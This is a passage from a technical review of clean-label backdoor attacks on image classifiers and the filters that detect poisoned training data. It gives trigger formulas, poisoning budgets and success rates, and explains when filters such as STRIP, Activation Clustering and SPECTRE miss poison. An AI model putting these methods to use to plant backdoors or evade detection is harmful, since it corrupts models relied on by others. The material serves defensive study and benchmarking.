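The input-aware attack, WaNet, ISSBA and DFST all rely on false labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that a defender can easily narrow the search for such labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted CIFAR-10 images and ran it on a training set of 50,000, in which 100 images carried a BadNets patch and a false label. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned images. A random sample of 300 would include fewer than one on average.

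A clean-label attacker avoids this by altering only images already in the target class, but true labels also make the trigger harder to learn.

### Why a model ignores the trigger

If the target class is "bird" and the attacker puts a patch on some of the bird pictures, the model can still recognise the birds by their wings and beaks, which it learns from thousands of other pictures. The loss on the patched pictures is already low without the patch, so training does little to link the patch to the label.

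Turner and colleagues added patches to correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images. Even when they patched 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, about 75 images were enough for a strong backdoor. Zeng and colleagues compared true and false labels using 25 poisoned images each. Keeping the labels true cut the ASR of BadNets from 88.1% to 2.6% and that of Blended from 78.0% to 1.4%. In their tests, an ordinary trigger worked with true labels only if the attacker poisoned a very large share of the class, such as 70%.

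Poisoning a large share of a class can reduce the model's accuracy on clean images from that class. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every image in the target class, the model relied on it completely and misclassified the class's clean test images. This damage can be hard to see in overall accuracy because the other nine classes are unaffected, so Zeng and colleagues report clean accuracy for the target class separately.

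### Label-consistent attacks: making the content harder to use

Turner and colleagues propose two ways to damage the features that compete with the trigger. In both, the attacker alters each bird image so that it is hard for a model to recognise but still looks like a bird to a person, then adds the patch and keeps the label.

One uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic picture G(z). The attacker finds z₁, whose picture is close to the bird, and z₂, whose picture is close to an image from another class, such as a horse. The poisoned image is a blend of the two:

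x′ = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

A small τ gives an image of a bird that looks slightly like a horse. (The published formula swaps the two weights, but the paper's example images match the version given here.) Turner and colleagues set τ to 0.2, which kept the labels plausible in all the images they inspected.

The other method uses adversarial noise. The attacker takes a separate model that has already finished training and searches for the small change that most increases its loss on the true label y:

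x′ = the image that maximises L(F(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ε limits the size of the change, and the value used for CIFAR-10 allows a typical change of about 5 brightness levels out of 255. With 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the class), the adversarial version exceeded 50% ASR for half of the ten classes. The same patch on otherwise unaltered images had no effect with fewer than 300 poisoned images.

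The adversarial version worked better than the GAN version. Turner and colleagues suggest that because GAN blends tend to be blurry, the model may learn to use the trigger only when an image has few other clear features. Adversarial noise adds features of a wrong class, so to fit the label, the model has to rely on the trigger even when other features indicate a different class. The same conflict arises at test time when the attacker puts the trigger on an image of a horse. Consistent with this explanation, a little random noise made the attack stronger, while heavy noise, which removes the image's features altogether, made it weaker.

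During training, the model's loss on the poisoned images with the trigger was as low as on clean images or lower. Without the trigger, the loss stayed high throughout, so the model had not learned to recognise these birds by their own features.

A black-and-white patch would still look suspicious, so Turner and colleagues made it fainter, changing each pixel by only 16 levels. They also copied it into all four corners, because the random flips and crops used in ordinary training made a single-corner patch ineffective. This version needed at least 300 images. The attacker can use the full-strength patch at test time, and its ASR was close to 100% wherever the faint patch's was above 20%.

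The adversarial noise differs between training images, but the trigger is the same patch on every test image, and the attacker adds no noise to those images. The noise also depends on the model used to compute it. When Zhu and colleagues computed it with VGG-16 and poisoned 8% of CIFAR-10, the ASR was 87.0% on another VGG-16 but only 65.8% on ResNet-18.

### SIG: a faint wave

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, leave the image's content alone and add a simple signal to it. Their attack, which later papers call SIG, requires no model. For road signs, the signal is a wave:

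v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

Here j is the pixel's column, m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the picture and Δ is their height. The waves appear as faint light and dark vertical bands. For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues use a ramp, v(i, j) = jΔ/m, which gradually brightens the dark background from left to right. The ramp didn't work on road signs because their varied textures made it hard for the network to detect the ramp.

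The attacker wants the signal to be sufficient, but not necessary, for the model to predict the target class. If the attacker poisons too few images, the model doesn't learn to associate the signal with the class, and if too many, it no longer classifies clean members of the class correctly.

On digits, the attack's success depended heavily on the target. With 20% of the class poisoned, the ASR was 77% for the digit 2 but 23% for the digit 4. Poisoning 40% raised the ASR to 85% for 2 and 69% for 4, and a stronger ramp at test time raised it to 92% for 4. The ASR fell rapidly when less than 20% of the class was poisoned. Barni and colleagues cite a dirty-label attack that needed only 1–4%.

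The road-sign results are less convincing. Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class and averaged the ASR over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, which overstates how well the trigger works in general. When the target was a speed-limit sign, the attack generally worked best on other speed-limit signs. The trigger was apparently most effective on images that already resembled the target class, so an image's content can compete with a weak trigger at test time as well as during training.

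### Matching features instead of showing the trigger

The training images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* don't contain the trigger at all. The attacker picks one source class, say dogs, and puts a patch on a picture of a dog. The attacker then alters a picture of a bird until its latent representation resembles that of the patched dog, while its pixels stay close to the original bird. In symbols, the attacker looks for the image z that minimises

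‖φ(z) − φ(s)‖², subject to no pixel of z differing from the bird by more than ε

where φ computes the latent representation and s is the patched dog. The victim trains on z with the label "bird". Because the patched dog lies close to z in the latent representation, the model is likely to call it a bird too. The victim sees the patch for the first time at test time, when the attacker uses it.

In the ImageNet experiments, the patch covered 30 × 30 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, ε was 16 levels, and the attacker added 100 altered images to a target class of 800. The victim fine-tuned an existing network. Zeng and colleagues point out that the attacker knew this network and could match its features directly. A victim who trains from scratch has a different φ. When Zeng and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, the ASR was 4.9% on images from the source class.

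Sleeper Agent, a later attack, matches gradients instead of features. It alters bird images so that training on them changes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on patched dog images labeled "bird". This works on models trained from scratch, but its ASR in the same 25-image test was only 6.0%. Both attacks work on just one source class at a time.

### Narcissus: a trigger that already resembles the class

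The attacks so far start with an arbitrary trigger and then try to tie it to the target class. Zeng and colleagues instead look for a trigger that a model already associates with that class. Let D be the attacker's examples from the target class t, and F_s a surrogate, a model the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's. Narcissus finds one noise pattern δ for all of D:

minimise over δ: Σₓ L(F_s(x + δ), t), subject to no value in δ exceeding 16 levels

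The images x are already birds, and the attacker searches for noise that increases the surrogate's confidence in that label. Zeng and colleagues describe δ as pointing towards the inside of the class. This direction depends mainly on what birds have in common, whereas noise that pushes a dog just over the boundary into "bird" depends on where a particular model's boundary lies, and so on its other training data. This may explain why δ still worked when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures and training data.

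The attacker needs no examples from the victim's other classes. The surrogate model first trains on public images from other sources to learn general visual features, then trains briefly on the attacker's target-class examples. For the CIFAR-10 attack, the public images came from Tiny ImageNet, which had no classes in common with CIFAR-10. An attack on face recognition used a collection of celebrity photographs.

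Zeng and colleagues tested Narcissus on three datasets:

- On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 25 of 50,000 images, a rate of 0.05%, and the ASR was 97.4%.
- On PubFig, a set of 83 people's faces, they poisoned 3 of 12,454 images and the ASR was 99.9%.
- On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they poisoned 50 of 100,000 images and the ASR was 85.8%.

None of the other clean-label attacks exceeded 6% on any of them. Accuracy on clean images of the target class barely changed.

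At test time, the attacker used the trigger at three times its training strength. This makes it harder to tell how much the poisoning contributed, because strong noise that makes one model predict "bird" might do the same to another model without any poisoning. The paper reports an ASR of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model. If that figure refers to this trigger at its test-time strength, the poisoned images account for nearly all of the effect.

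Narcissus uses the same δ for every image, so it combines correct labels with a fixed trigger. Keeping the labels correct while varying the trigger is more difficult, because a varied trigger is harder for the model to learn.

### BAAT: attributes as triggers

The obvious way to make an attack with varied triggers clean-label is to poison only the target class. Zhu and colleagues tried this with WaNet and ISSBA on 100 ImageNet classes, poisoning 400 of the 500 images in the target class. The ASR never exceeded 2.2%.

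They give two reasons. The first is the strength of the image's own content. They added adversarial noise of up to 16 levels to every training image to weaken the features of its true class, and a ResNet-18 trained on these images still classified 64.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 79.8% without the noise.

The other reason is that varied triggers are hard to learn. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took the noise that ISSBA had computed for one image and added it to all the poisoned images. At low poisoning rates such as 1%, this fixed version had an ASR more than 30 percentage points higher than the varied one, and a fixed version of WaNet showed a similar advantage. They also prove that a fixed trigger produces at least as much confidence in the target class as a varied one. But the proof treats the network as a simpler kind of model and assumes that images are uniformly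 distributed, which real photographs are not, so the experiment is better evidence.

With VGG-16 and the same number of poisoned images, WaNet's ASR was 76.4% with false labels and 2.2% with true ones. ISSBA failed with both, at 1.5% and 0.9%, so its results show little about the effect of labels. Stronger triggers didn't solve the problem. A stronger warp raised WaNet's ASR to 60.0% on ResNet-18 but visibly distorted the images, while multiplying ISSBA's noise by eight gave an ASR of only 1.5%.

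Zhu and colleagues conclude that noise has to be faint because it is unrelated to the picture's content. A change to something the picture shows can be much larger and still look natural. In BAAT, the attacker uses a ready-made image editor to give the target person an unusual hairstyle, a tall purple hi-top, in some of their photographs, and leaves the labels correct. At test time, the attacker edits someone else's photograph in the same way, and the model identifies them as the target. For general objects, the attacker applies an oil-painting style to the image, much as DFST applies sunset light, but keeps the labels correct.

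| Dataset | Poisoned images | ASR, VGG-16 | ASR, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faces of 20 people (VGGFace2)** | 320 of 8,000 (80% of the target class) | 78.2% | 80.6% |
| **100 ImageNet classes** | 400 of 50,000 (80% of the target class) | 66.4% | 59.3% |

Other hairstyles gave attack success rates between 74.1% and 86.6%. On ImageNet, the poisoned model was slightly more accurate than the clean one, perhaps because correctly labelled paintings are useful training data.

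The attack is easier to notice than the term "clean-label" implies. Zhu and colleagues assume that whoever checks the dataset doesn't know what the target person normally looks like, but a checker who opened that person's folder would still find the same purple hairstyle in four out of five photographs. The hairstyle also gives the model a common feature to learn, although its pixels differ on each face.

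Before BAAT, *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) combined correct labels with varied triggers. A trained generator computes a separate trigger for each poisoned image in the target class. The victim fine-tunes an existing model on the data, and the attacker later uses the same generator on images from other classes.

### COMBAT: training the trigger against a stand-in victim

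When an attacker trains a trigger generator, the best trigger depends on the victim's model, which itself depends on the trigger. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) therefore alternates between training the generator and training a surrogate model that stands in for the victim's, before the attacker releases any data. The surrogate is trained as the victim's model would be, on clean images and on target-class images with the current triggers. The generator is trained to make its triggers work better on the current surrogate.

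The generator minimises

L_total = L_attack + λ₁L_size + λ₂L_clean

L_attack is low when the surrogate assigns triggered images to the target class, and L_size is low when the triggers are faint. L_clean is low when a separate model, trained only on clean data, still classifies triggered images correctly. Without L_clean, the generator tended to produce adversarial noise that fooled even unpoisoned models. A reviewer of the input-aware attack had objected that an attacker could use adversarial examples instead, and L_clean answers that objection. COMBAT also removes fine detail from the trigger and slightly blurs the poisoned image to reduce the unusual frequencies that some detectors rely on.

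Huynh and colleagues poisoned 5% of each dataset, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, and changed no pixel by more than 10 levels before the blur. Their attack success rate (ASR) was 97.7% on CIFAR-10, 83.8% on ten ImageNet classes and 99.8% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, SIG reached 69.4%, the label-consistent attack 65.7% and Sleeper Agent 60.9%.

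COMBAT counts as sample-specific because its generator computes each trigger from the image. But L_total has no term that rewards variety or penalises a trigger that works on another image. In Nguyen and Tran's experiments, a generator without a diversity loss produced the same pattern for every image, so COMBAT's triggers could also be very similar to each other. Huynh and colleagues present an explicitly input-aware version as a separate variant.

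### Choosing which images to poison

The label-consistent attack makes images hard to classify, but some images are already hard. *Wicked Oddities* (Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) observes that early clean-label attacks chose their images at random, although some images contribute much more to the attack than others. It reports that earlier work had identified three signs of a useful image: a high loss, a large gradient and frequent "forgetting", which happens when a model misclassifies an image that it classified correctly earlier in training.

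Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, combine the number of forgetting events with the variety of wrong classes the model predicts for an image. A bird that the model always mistakes for a plane may simply look like a plane, whereas one that it mistakes for a plane, a frog and a deer at different times has no dependable features of its own. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images (10% of the target class) poisoned.

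| How the attacker chooses images | BadNets patch | Blended overlay |
|---|---|---|
| **At random** | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| **Highest loss** | 52.7% | 59.4% |
| **Most forgetting events** | 71.7% | 71.1% |
| **Forgetting and variety combined** | 82.1% | 84.9% |

The last row gives the best of four ways of combining the two measures for each trigger, so part of its lead may come from having more attempts. The gain over random choice is too large for that to explain all of it. The selection also raised the ASR of a much fainter trigger, which slightly reduces the number of colours in the image, from 1.4% to 82.5%.

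The random baseline was unusually strong, though. Huynh and colleagues measured an ASR of 5.5% for a clean-label BadNets attack with five times as much poison. The two papers used different patches and training settings, so results for "clean-label BadNets" from different papers aren't comparable. Selection also loses some of the advantage of Narcissus, because the attacker has to train a model on the wrong classes to find out which of them it confuses with an image.

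### Checkerboard: a trigger from a formula

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Checkerboard* that an effective clean-label trigger needs no surrogate model or data. Their trigger makes pixels alternately slightly lighter and slightly darker, in a chessboard pattern.

They derive it by asking which fixed pattern would stand out most from natural variation between images. If adding αδ shifts every image by the same amount, and Σ is the covariance of clean images, the separation between clean and triggered images is

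(α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

A shift counts for more in directions where clean images vary little, as with SPECTRE's whitening, but here the directions are in pixel space instead of the space of latent representations.

The attacker doesn't know Σ, but neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Yang and colleagues build this into a simple approximation of Σ⁻¹. For a pattern g with values between −1 and 1, the goal becomes to maximise

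λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum covers all pairs of pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically, and λ and β are positive constants. Each pair contributes at most 4λ and each pixel at most β. A chessboard of 1s and −1s reaches both limits everywhere, so no other pattern can score higher.

Poisoning 20 CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% of the training set, gave an ASR of 95.7%, and poisoning a single image gave 74.4%. Models trained on clean data assigned at most 5.2% of triggered images to the target class, so the trigger had little effect without poisoning. Transformer networks, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, learned the trigger less readily when trained from scratch, and one of them, ViT-Small, had an ASR of 35.8%.

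The theory explains only part of this success. Yang and colleagues also used real CIFAR-10 data to search for the most separable pattern. The ASR was 10.2% when the pattern could change red, green and blue independently, and 93.5% when it had to change all three equally. The unrestricted search includes every pattern available to the restricted one, so its best pattern should be at least as separable, yet the model learned it far less well. Evidently, pixel separability alone doesn't determine what a network will learn.

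### Small budgets and many classes

Yang and colleagues retested the older attacks with as little poison as they used for their own. Apart from BAAT, which edits attributes, each attack could change a pixel by at most 10 levels, or 16 on ImageNet, and used the same strength at test time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 images | CIFAR-100, 50 images | CelebA, 20 images | 100 ImageNet classes, 520 images |
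|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label-consistent** | 0.57% | 0.15% | 6.11% | 0.13% |
| **SIG** | 0.36% | 0.35% | 7.17% | 0.11% |
| **Narcissus** | 0.53% | 11.42% | 8.29% | 10.25% |
| **COMBAT** | 6.08% | 4.77% | 36.45% | 57.68% |
| **BAAT** | 34.99% | 83.30% | 37.01% | 93.40% |
| **Checkerboard** | 95.72% | 96.39% | 100.00% | 83.76% |

COMBAT's drop on CIFAR-10, from 97.7% to 6.1%, is unsurprising because Huynh and colleagues had poisoned 2,500 images instead of 20. The Narcissus result is harder to explain, since Zeng and colleagues reached 97.4% with 25 images, only five more. They also allowed a stronger trigger during training, tripled its strength at test time and targeted a different class. Any of these differences could matter, and the retest does not isolate their effects. Increasing the test strength by half raised the ASR only to 0.97%. The table is therefore a fair comparison of the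 attacks under one tight budget, but not of their best performance.

Clean-label attacks are also harder on datasets with many classes, because the target class is a smaller share of the data. It makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, so even poisoning the entire class would fall short of COMBAT's 5% poisoning rate.

Yang and colleagues encountered this limit in *SCR*, their November 2026 study of filters, which shares several authors with *Checkerboard*. They wanted to test filters only against attacks with an ASR above 80%. COMBAT, SIG and the label-consistent attack exceeded 80% on CIFAR-10, but none of them did on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet in any configuration they tried. BAAT exceeded it on both, with 10% of the target class poisoned on CIFAR-100 and 50% on Tiny ImageNet.

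The limit applies to those three attacks, not to clean-label attacks in general. Checkerboard reached 96.4% on CIFAR-100 with only 50 images, and Narcissus had already reached 85.8% on Tiny ImageNet in its own paper. But *SCR* includes neither, so BAAT is the only clean-label attack among the nine it uses on each of the larger datasets. A filter's average score on those datasets therefore mostly reflects how well it finds images with false labels.

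## Why varied triggers and correct labels defeat some filters and not others

Varying the trigger should defeat filters that copy it onto other images, and labeling the poisoned images correctly should defeat filters that look for wrong labels. With either change, a model can still represent all the poisoned images similarly, so filters that look for a separate group in latent space may still find them. Tests on CIFAR-10 mostly support this reasoning, but the number of poisoned images often matters more than the kind of trigger.

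### Many triggers, one internal signal

STRIP, SentiNet and Neural Cleanse should all fail if each trigger works only on its own image. If triggers vary between images but still work on other images, as ISSBA's did on faces, they protect the attack much less from these filters.

A latent filter leaves each image unchanged and compares representations. Write h(x) for the latent representation of image x. The final layer of a typical classifier gives each class j a score

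sⱼ(x) = wⱼ · h(x) + cⱼ

where wⱼ is a list of weights and cⱼ is a constant, and the model chooses the class with the highest score. If a trigger works, the triggered image T(x) must satisfy

(wₜ − wⱼ) · h(T(x)) > cⱼ − cₜ for every class j other than the target t

These conditions are the same for every image, whatever its trigger looks like, so the network may learn to convert many different pixel patterns into the same change in h.

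*Kill it with FIRE* (2026), a method for suppressing backdoors at run time, estimates that change by averaging over N images:

b = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(T(xᵢ)) − h(xᵢ)]

Each difference has a part shared by all the images and a part specific to one image. The specific parts tend to cancel in the average, which leaves the shared direction b. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that someone who knows the trigger can easily find such a direction, and its tests include WaNet and ISSBA. With these two attacks, the direction reached the part of the network that summarises the whole image at an earlier layer than with fixed triggers. According to the paper, this is because the network can detect the attacks' small changes in each square of the image separately.

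A filter has a harder task because it receives a mixture of clean and poisoned images, with no clean copy of each poisoned one to subtract. The argument is also incomplete, because clean images of the target class satisfy the inequality too. A shared push towards "aeroplane" explains why triggered images should resemble each other, but not why they should differ from real aeroplanes.

### Why poisoned images form their own group

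*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) offers two explanations for the difference, and both may be true. One, which Tran and colleagues had also given, is that the trigger's signal has to be strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. The other is that the model learns two nearly unrelated tasks, recognising objects and recognising the trigger, and training doesn't require it to represent the results similarly.

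One study trained small ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images per attack, then measured the separation between clean and poisoned images in the target class.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Poisoned images found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| **BadNets** | 0.474 | 100% |
| **Input-aware** | 0.436 | 99.8% |
| **Label-consistent** | 0.396 | 100% |
| **ISSBA** | 0.393 | 100% |
| **TaCT** | 0.287 | 100% |
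| **Blended** | 0.261 | 96.4% |

The 2017 Blended attack uses false labels and the same overlay every time, yet its poisoned images were the least separate from the clean ones. Spreading a faint fixed pattern over the picture hid the poisoned images better than varying the trigger or keeping the labels correct. SPECTRE removed only 0.2% of the clean images in each case. These figures somewhat overstate the filter's performance, because Qi and colleagues ran it on models trained with and without random flips and crops and reported the better result.

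Both explanations imply that separation arises during training, as the network adapts its representation to the trigger. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report results that fit this. When they trained a network from scratch on data with 20% Blended poison, Spectral Signatures found 97.7% of the poisoned images and Activation Clustering found 96.9%. They then took a network already trained on other images and retrained only its last layer, so the latent representation could not change. Spectral Signatures found 11.6% and Activation Clustering 0.6%. SPECTRE's result fell less, from 99.7% to 68.5%. The second experiment also used a much smaller training set, which may account for part of the drop.

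### What a correct label removes

Clean-label attacks leave no wrong labels for label checks or Activation Clustering's exclusionary reclassification to detect. Abbasi and colleagues write in their survey that clean-label poison also defeats ordinary spectral filters.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) shows why varied triggers and correct labels need separate treatment. It measures how uncertain two models are about each training image. A weak model is used to find labels that don't fit the picture, and a suspect model, which may have learned the backdoor, is unusually confident when the trigger is present. Poisoned images from SIG and the label-consistent attack overlap with clean ones under the weak model but still tend to differ from them under the suspect model. ISSBA's poisoned images, which have varied triggers and false labels,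 score much like those from an ordinary fixed-trigger attack.

A correct label could still shrink the latent gap, because the trigger no longer has to move the image out of another class. The label-consistent attack loses much of this advantage by damaging the bird in the picture so that the model has to rely on the trigger. Its silhouette score was almost the same as ISSBA's. In *Checkerboard*, Yang and colleagues write that a fixed trigger must shift the features distinctively and consistently, or the model will learn the class's own content instead. Latent filters look for this same kind of shift.

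Narcissus reduces this conflict by using a trigger that resembles the target class. If the trigger makes the network's features for a bird image slightly more typical of birds, the shift may be in a direction in which clean bird images already vary, so even whitening might not expose it.

### The filters against seven attacks

To benchmark filters, Qi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and ran each experiment three times. They used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well, so the rates differ between attacks. Each cell gives the average true positive rate, then the average false positive rate, in per cent.

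| Attack and poisoning rate | SentiNet | STRIP | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BadNets, 0.3%** | 100 / 5.0 | 100 / 10.1 | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 2.5 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 2.0 |
| **Blended, 0.3%** | 2.2 / 5.0 | 14.0 / 10.0 | 91.8 / 4.2 | 65.6 / 3.6 | 93.1 / 0 | 100 / 2.0 |
| **Input-aware, 0.3%** | 100 / 5.0 | 99.8 / 10.0 | 68.0 / 4.3 | 0 / 4.8 | 96.0 / 0 | 100 / 2.0 |
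| **ISSBA, 2%** | 9.7 / 5.0 | 67.4 / 10.0 | 94.7 / 28.7 | 93.1 / 3.1 | 92.4 / 0 | 92.8 / 9.3 |
| **WaNet, 5%** | 2.3 / 5.0 | 4.3 / 9.7 | 87.2 / 48.0 | 94.8 / 3.8 | 87.7 / 0 | 88.7 / 22.7 |
| **Label-consistent, 0.3%** | 2.0 / 5.0 | 100 / 10.3 | 58.7 / 4.3 | 0 / 5.6 | 100 / 1.9 | 100 / 2.0 |
| **SIG, 2%** | 34.0 / 5.0 | 97.5 / 9.5 | 99.0 / 28.6 | 99.5 / 2.6 | 98.0 / 0 | 99.0 / 13.3 |

SCAn and SPECTRE found at least 87% of the poisoned images from every attack in the table, including all three that vary their pixel changes and both that keep labels correct. Spectral Signatures found 99.0% of SIG's poisoned images, so the survey's statement about spectral filters is too broad.

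STRIP found nearly all the poisoned images from the two clean-label attacks, as expected of a method that ignores labels. Whether a trigger varies doesn't fully explain which attacks STRIP missed. It caught only 14.0% of Blended's poisoned images, although the overlay never changes, and 4.3% of WaNet's, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 10% of images at random. A faint overlay and a slight warp both weaken when STRIP blends another picture over them. SentiNet also missed the fixed overlay, as expected.

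STRIP averaged 67.4% on ISSBA, but the runs varied too widely for that average to be typical. The standard deviation was 45.8 points, about what two runs near 94% and one near 15% would produce. The models Qi and colleagues retrained after filtering show the same split, with an average ASR of 33.8% and a standard deviation of 46.7 points.

The false positive rates mostly reflect how many images each method removes by design. STRIP's rate was set at 10% and SentiNet's at 5%. At a 2% poisoning rate, Spectral Signatures removes 1,500 images from each of ten classes, nearly all of them clean. For WaNet, it removed half of each class, the most the benchmark allows. Removing a random half would have caught about half of the poison, so catching 87.2% is better than chance, but the retrained model's clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%.

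### Did the benchmark weaken the input-aware attack?

The benchmark's settings list no cross-trigger images for the input-aware attack, so its triggers may have been reusable. That would explain why STRIP did so much better than in Nguyen and Tran's own test. Two other results also suggest that the triggers were reusable. SentiNet caught every poisoned image, and a repair based on Neural Cleanse cut the ASR from 99.3% to 5.1%.

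If the cross-trigger images were missing, the latent results for this attack should also be read with caution. TaCT shows that adding correctly labelled images with the trigger can bring poisoned and clean representations closer together, so SCAn and SPECTRE might have found less of the poison if the data had included cross-trigger images. Gao, Peng and colleagues state in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, citing an earlier paper, that SCAn fails against dynamic triggers, but in the benchmark it found 96.0% of them. The settings for the separability experiments list no cross-trigger images either.

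WaNet is better evidence that a latent filter can find varied pixel changes. The benchmark did include WaNet's cover images, which are correctly labelled and have an altered warp, and four filters still found at least 87% of the poisoned images. But WaNet applies the same warp to every poisoned image, and the attacker poisoned 2,500 images instead of 150.

### When there is too little poison

Poisoning rate explains Activation Clustering's results in the benchmark better than attack type does. It found at least 93% of the poisoned samples in the three attacks with poisoning rates of 2% or more. At 0.3%, it found all of the poisoned samples from BadNets, some from Blended and none from the input-aware or label-consistent attacks.

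The earlier k-means calculation predicts a large effect. At a rate of 0.3%, the 150 poisoned images make up about 3% of the target class, and the best split separates them from the clean images only if the two groups are more than about 4.7 standard deviations apart. At a rate of 2%, SIG's 1,000 images make up 20% of the class, and about 2 standard deviations is enough.

Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by doubling the number of poisoned images from 150 to 300. Activation Clustering's detection rate rose from 30.6% to 95.7% for the input-aware attack, from 33.3% to 100% for the label-consistent attack, and from 0% to 85.3% for Blended. It stayed at 0% for ISSBA.

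Spectral Signatures has a related problem, because a small share of poisoned images adds little variance. In the one-direction model, where poison lies a distance d from the clean images, 500 poisoned images among 5,500 add about 0.083d² to the variance, while 25 among 5,000 add about 0.005d². If clean images vary little in the poison's direction but have a standard deviation of σ in some other direction, the poison produces the larger variance only when d exceeds about 3.5σ in the first case and 14σ in the second.

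The defender's main difficulty is finding the right direction. Once the defender has it, a small group of poisoned images is easier to pick out than a large one. Only 25 poisoned images barely shift the class average, so each of them scores about 0.99d² and each clean image about 0.000025d². The ratio is about 40,000 to one, compared with a hundred to one for the larger group.

Pan and colleagues varied the number of BadNets images while keeping the patch and the false labels the same. The table shows the share of the poisoned images that each filter found.

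| Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25** | 0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| **500** | 92.6% | 16.8% | 95.4% |
| **2,500** | 95.6% | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| **10,000** | 91.8% | 89.1% | 98.3% |
| **25,000** | 68.1% | 96.9% | 99.4% |

A visible patch and a false label were enough to evade all three filters when the attack used only 25 images. Narcissus also needs only 25. In the same study, Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and STRIP found none of the Narcissus images, but they also missed at least 19 of the 25 BadNets images. The Narcissus result alone is therefore little evidence about the effect of correct labels or of the trigger.

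A newer filter called confusion training, which disrupts what a model learns from clean images, allows a better comparison. It missed only one of 25 BadNets images and two of 25 Blended images, but it missed every Narcissus image. Gao and colleagues later measured a detection rate of 12% on Narcissus at the same poisoning rate. The scarcity of poisoned images can't explain this difference. Correct labels probably don't either, since confusion training found every poisoned image from the label-consistent attack in both Pan and colleagues' tests and the benchmark. The remaining explanation, which Pan and colleagues also give, is that the Narcissus trigger resembles the target class.

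### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, or 500 images, and a filter has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The filter misses 25 poisoned images and discards 2,475 clean ones. About 16% of the images it removes are poisoned. If the attacker had poisoned only 25 images, the same filter would remove about 24 of them along with about 2,500 clean images, so fewer than 1% of the images it removed would be poisoned.

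Whether 25 remaining poisoned images still create a backdoor depends on the attack. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, 25 images were enough for a strong backdoor with either Narcissus or dirty-label BadNets. BadNets was weaker in Pan and colleagues' experiments, where a model retrained with about 25 BadNets images remaining had an ASR of 3.4%, and one retrained with 109 had an ASR of 48.4%. Pan and colleagues say a filter has failed if it leaves more than 30 poisoned images, because they found that this many could still produce an ASR above 30%.

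WaNet needs far more poisoned images to work. SPECTRE missed about 280 of its 2,500 images in the benchmark, yet the retrained model's ASR was only 2.7%. The correctly labelled cover images may have helped, since they teach the model to ignore similar warps. A TPR of 89% was therefore enough against WaNet, even though 95.6% was not enough against BadNets in the tests by Pan and colleagues.

### When there is too much poison

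A filter that relies on poison being rare can also fail when poison is common. The benchmark's road-sign dataset has 39,211 training images, and WaNet's 5% rate poisons about 1,960 of them. The largest class has 2,250 images, according to Gao and colleagues, so whichever class the attacker targets, nearly half or more of the images with its label are poisoned. The benchmark's version of Activation Clustering removes a cluster only if it contains less than 35% of the class, so it can't remove a cluster containing all the poison. Activation Clustering and SPECTRE both found none of WaNet's poisoned road signs. SCAn, which doesn't use group size to decide what to remove, found 93.1% of them.

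The same thing may have happened when Pan and colleagues put WaNet triggers in 10% of CIFAR-10. The 5,000 poisoned images roughly matched the number of clean ones in the target class, and Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE found no more than 1% of them. But the number of poisoned images can't be the whole explanation, because SPECTRE found 98.3% of the BadNets images when the poisoning rate was 20%.

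### Separability depends on the trial model

Results for the same filter and attack can differ widely between papers. Activation Clustering found none of ISSBA's poison in the separability experiments with 150 or 300 images. It found 11.0% in Pan and colleagues' test with 500 images and 93.1% in the benchmark with 1,000. The trend fits the argument about scarcity, though the experiments also differed in other ways. *RPP* (2026), a study of filters for imbalanced datasets, reports 51.2%.

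Other disagreements have no such explanation. STRIP detected every BadNets image in the benchmark but only 25.4% in Pan and colleagues' test, which used more poison. SCAn, which was designed to detect TaCT, detected all of TaCT's poisoned CIFAR-10 images in the separability experiments but none in the benchmark. Mostly the same researchers ran both tests, each with 150 poisoned images. They used ResNet-20 in the separability experiments and ResNet-18 in the benchmark, and only in the separability experiments did they report the result from the better of two training methods.

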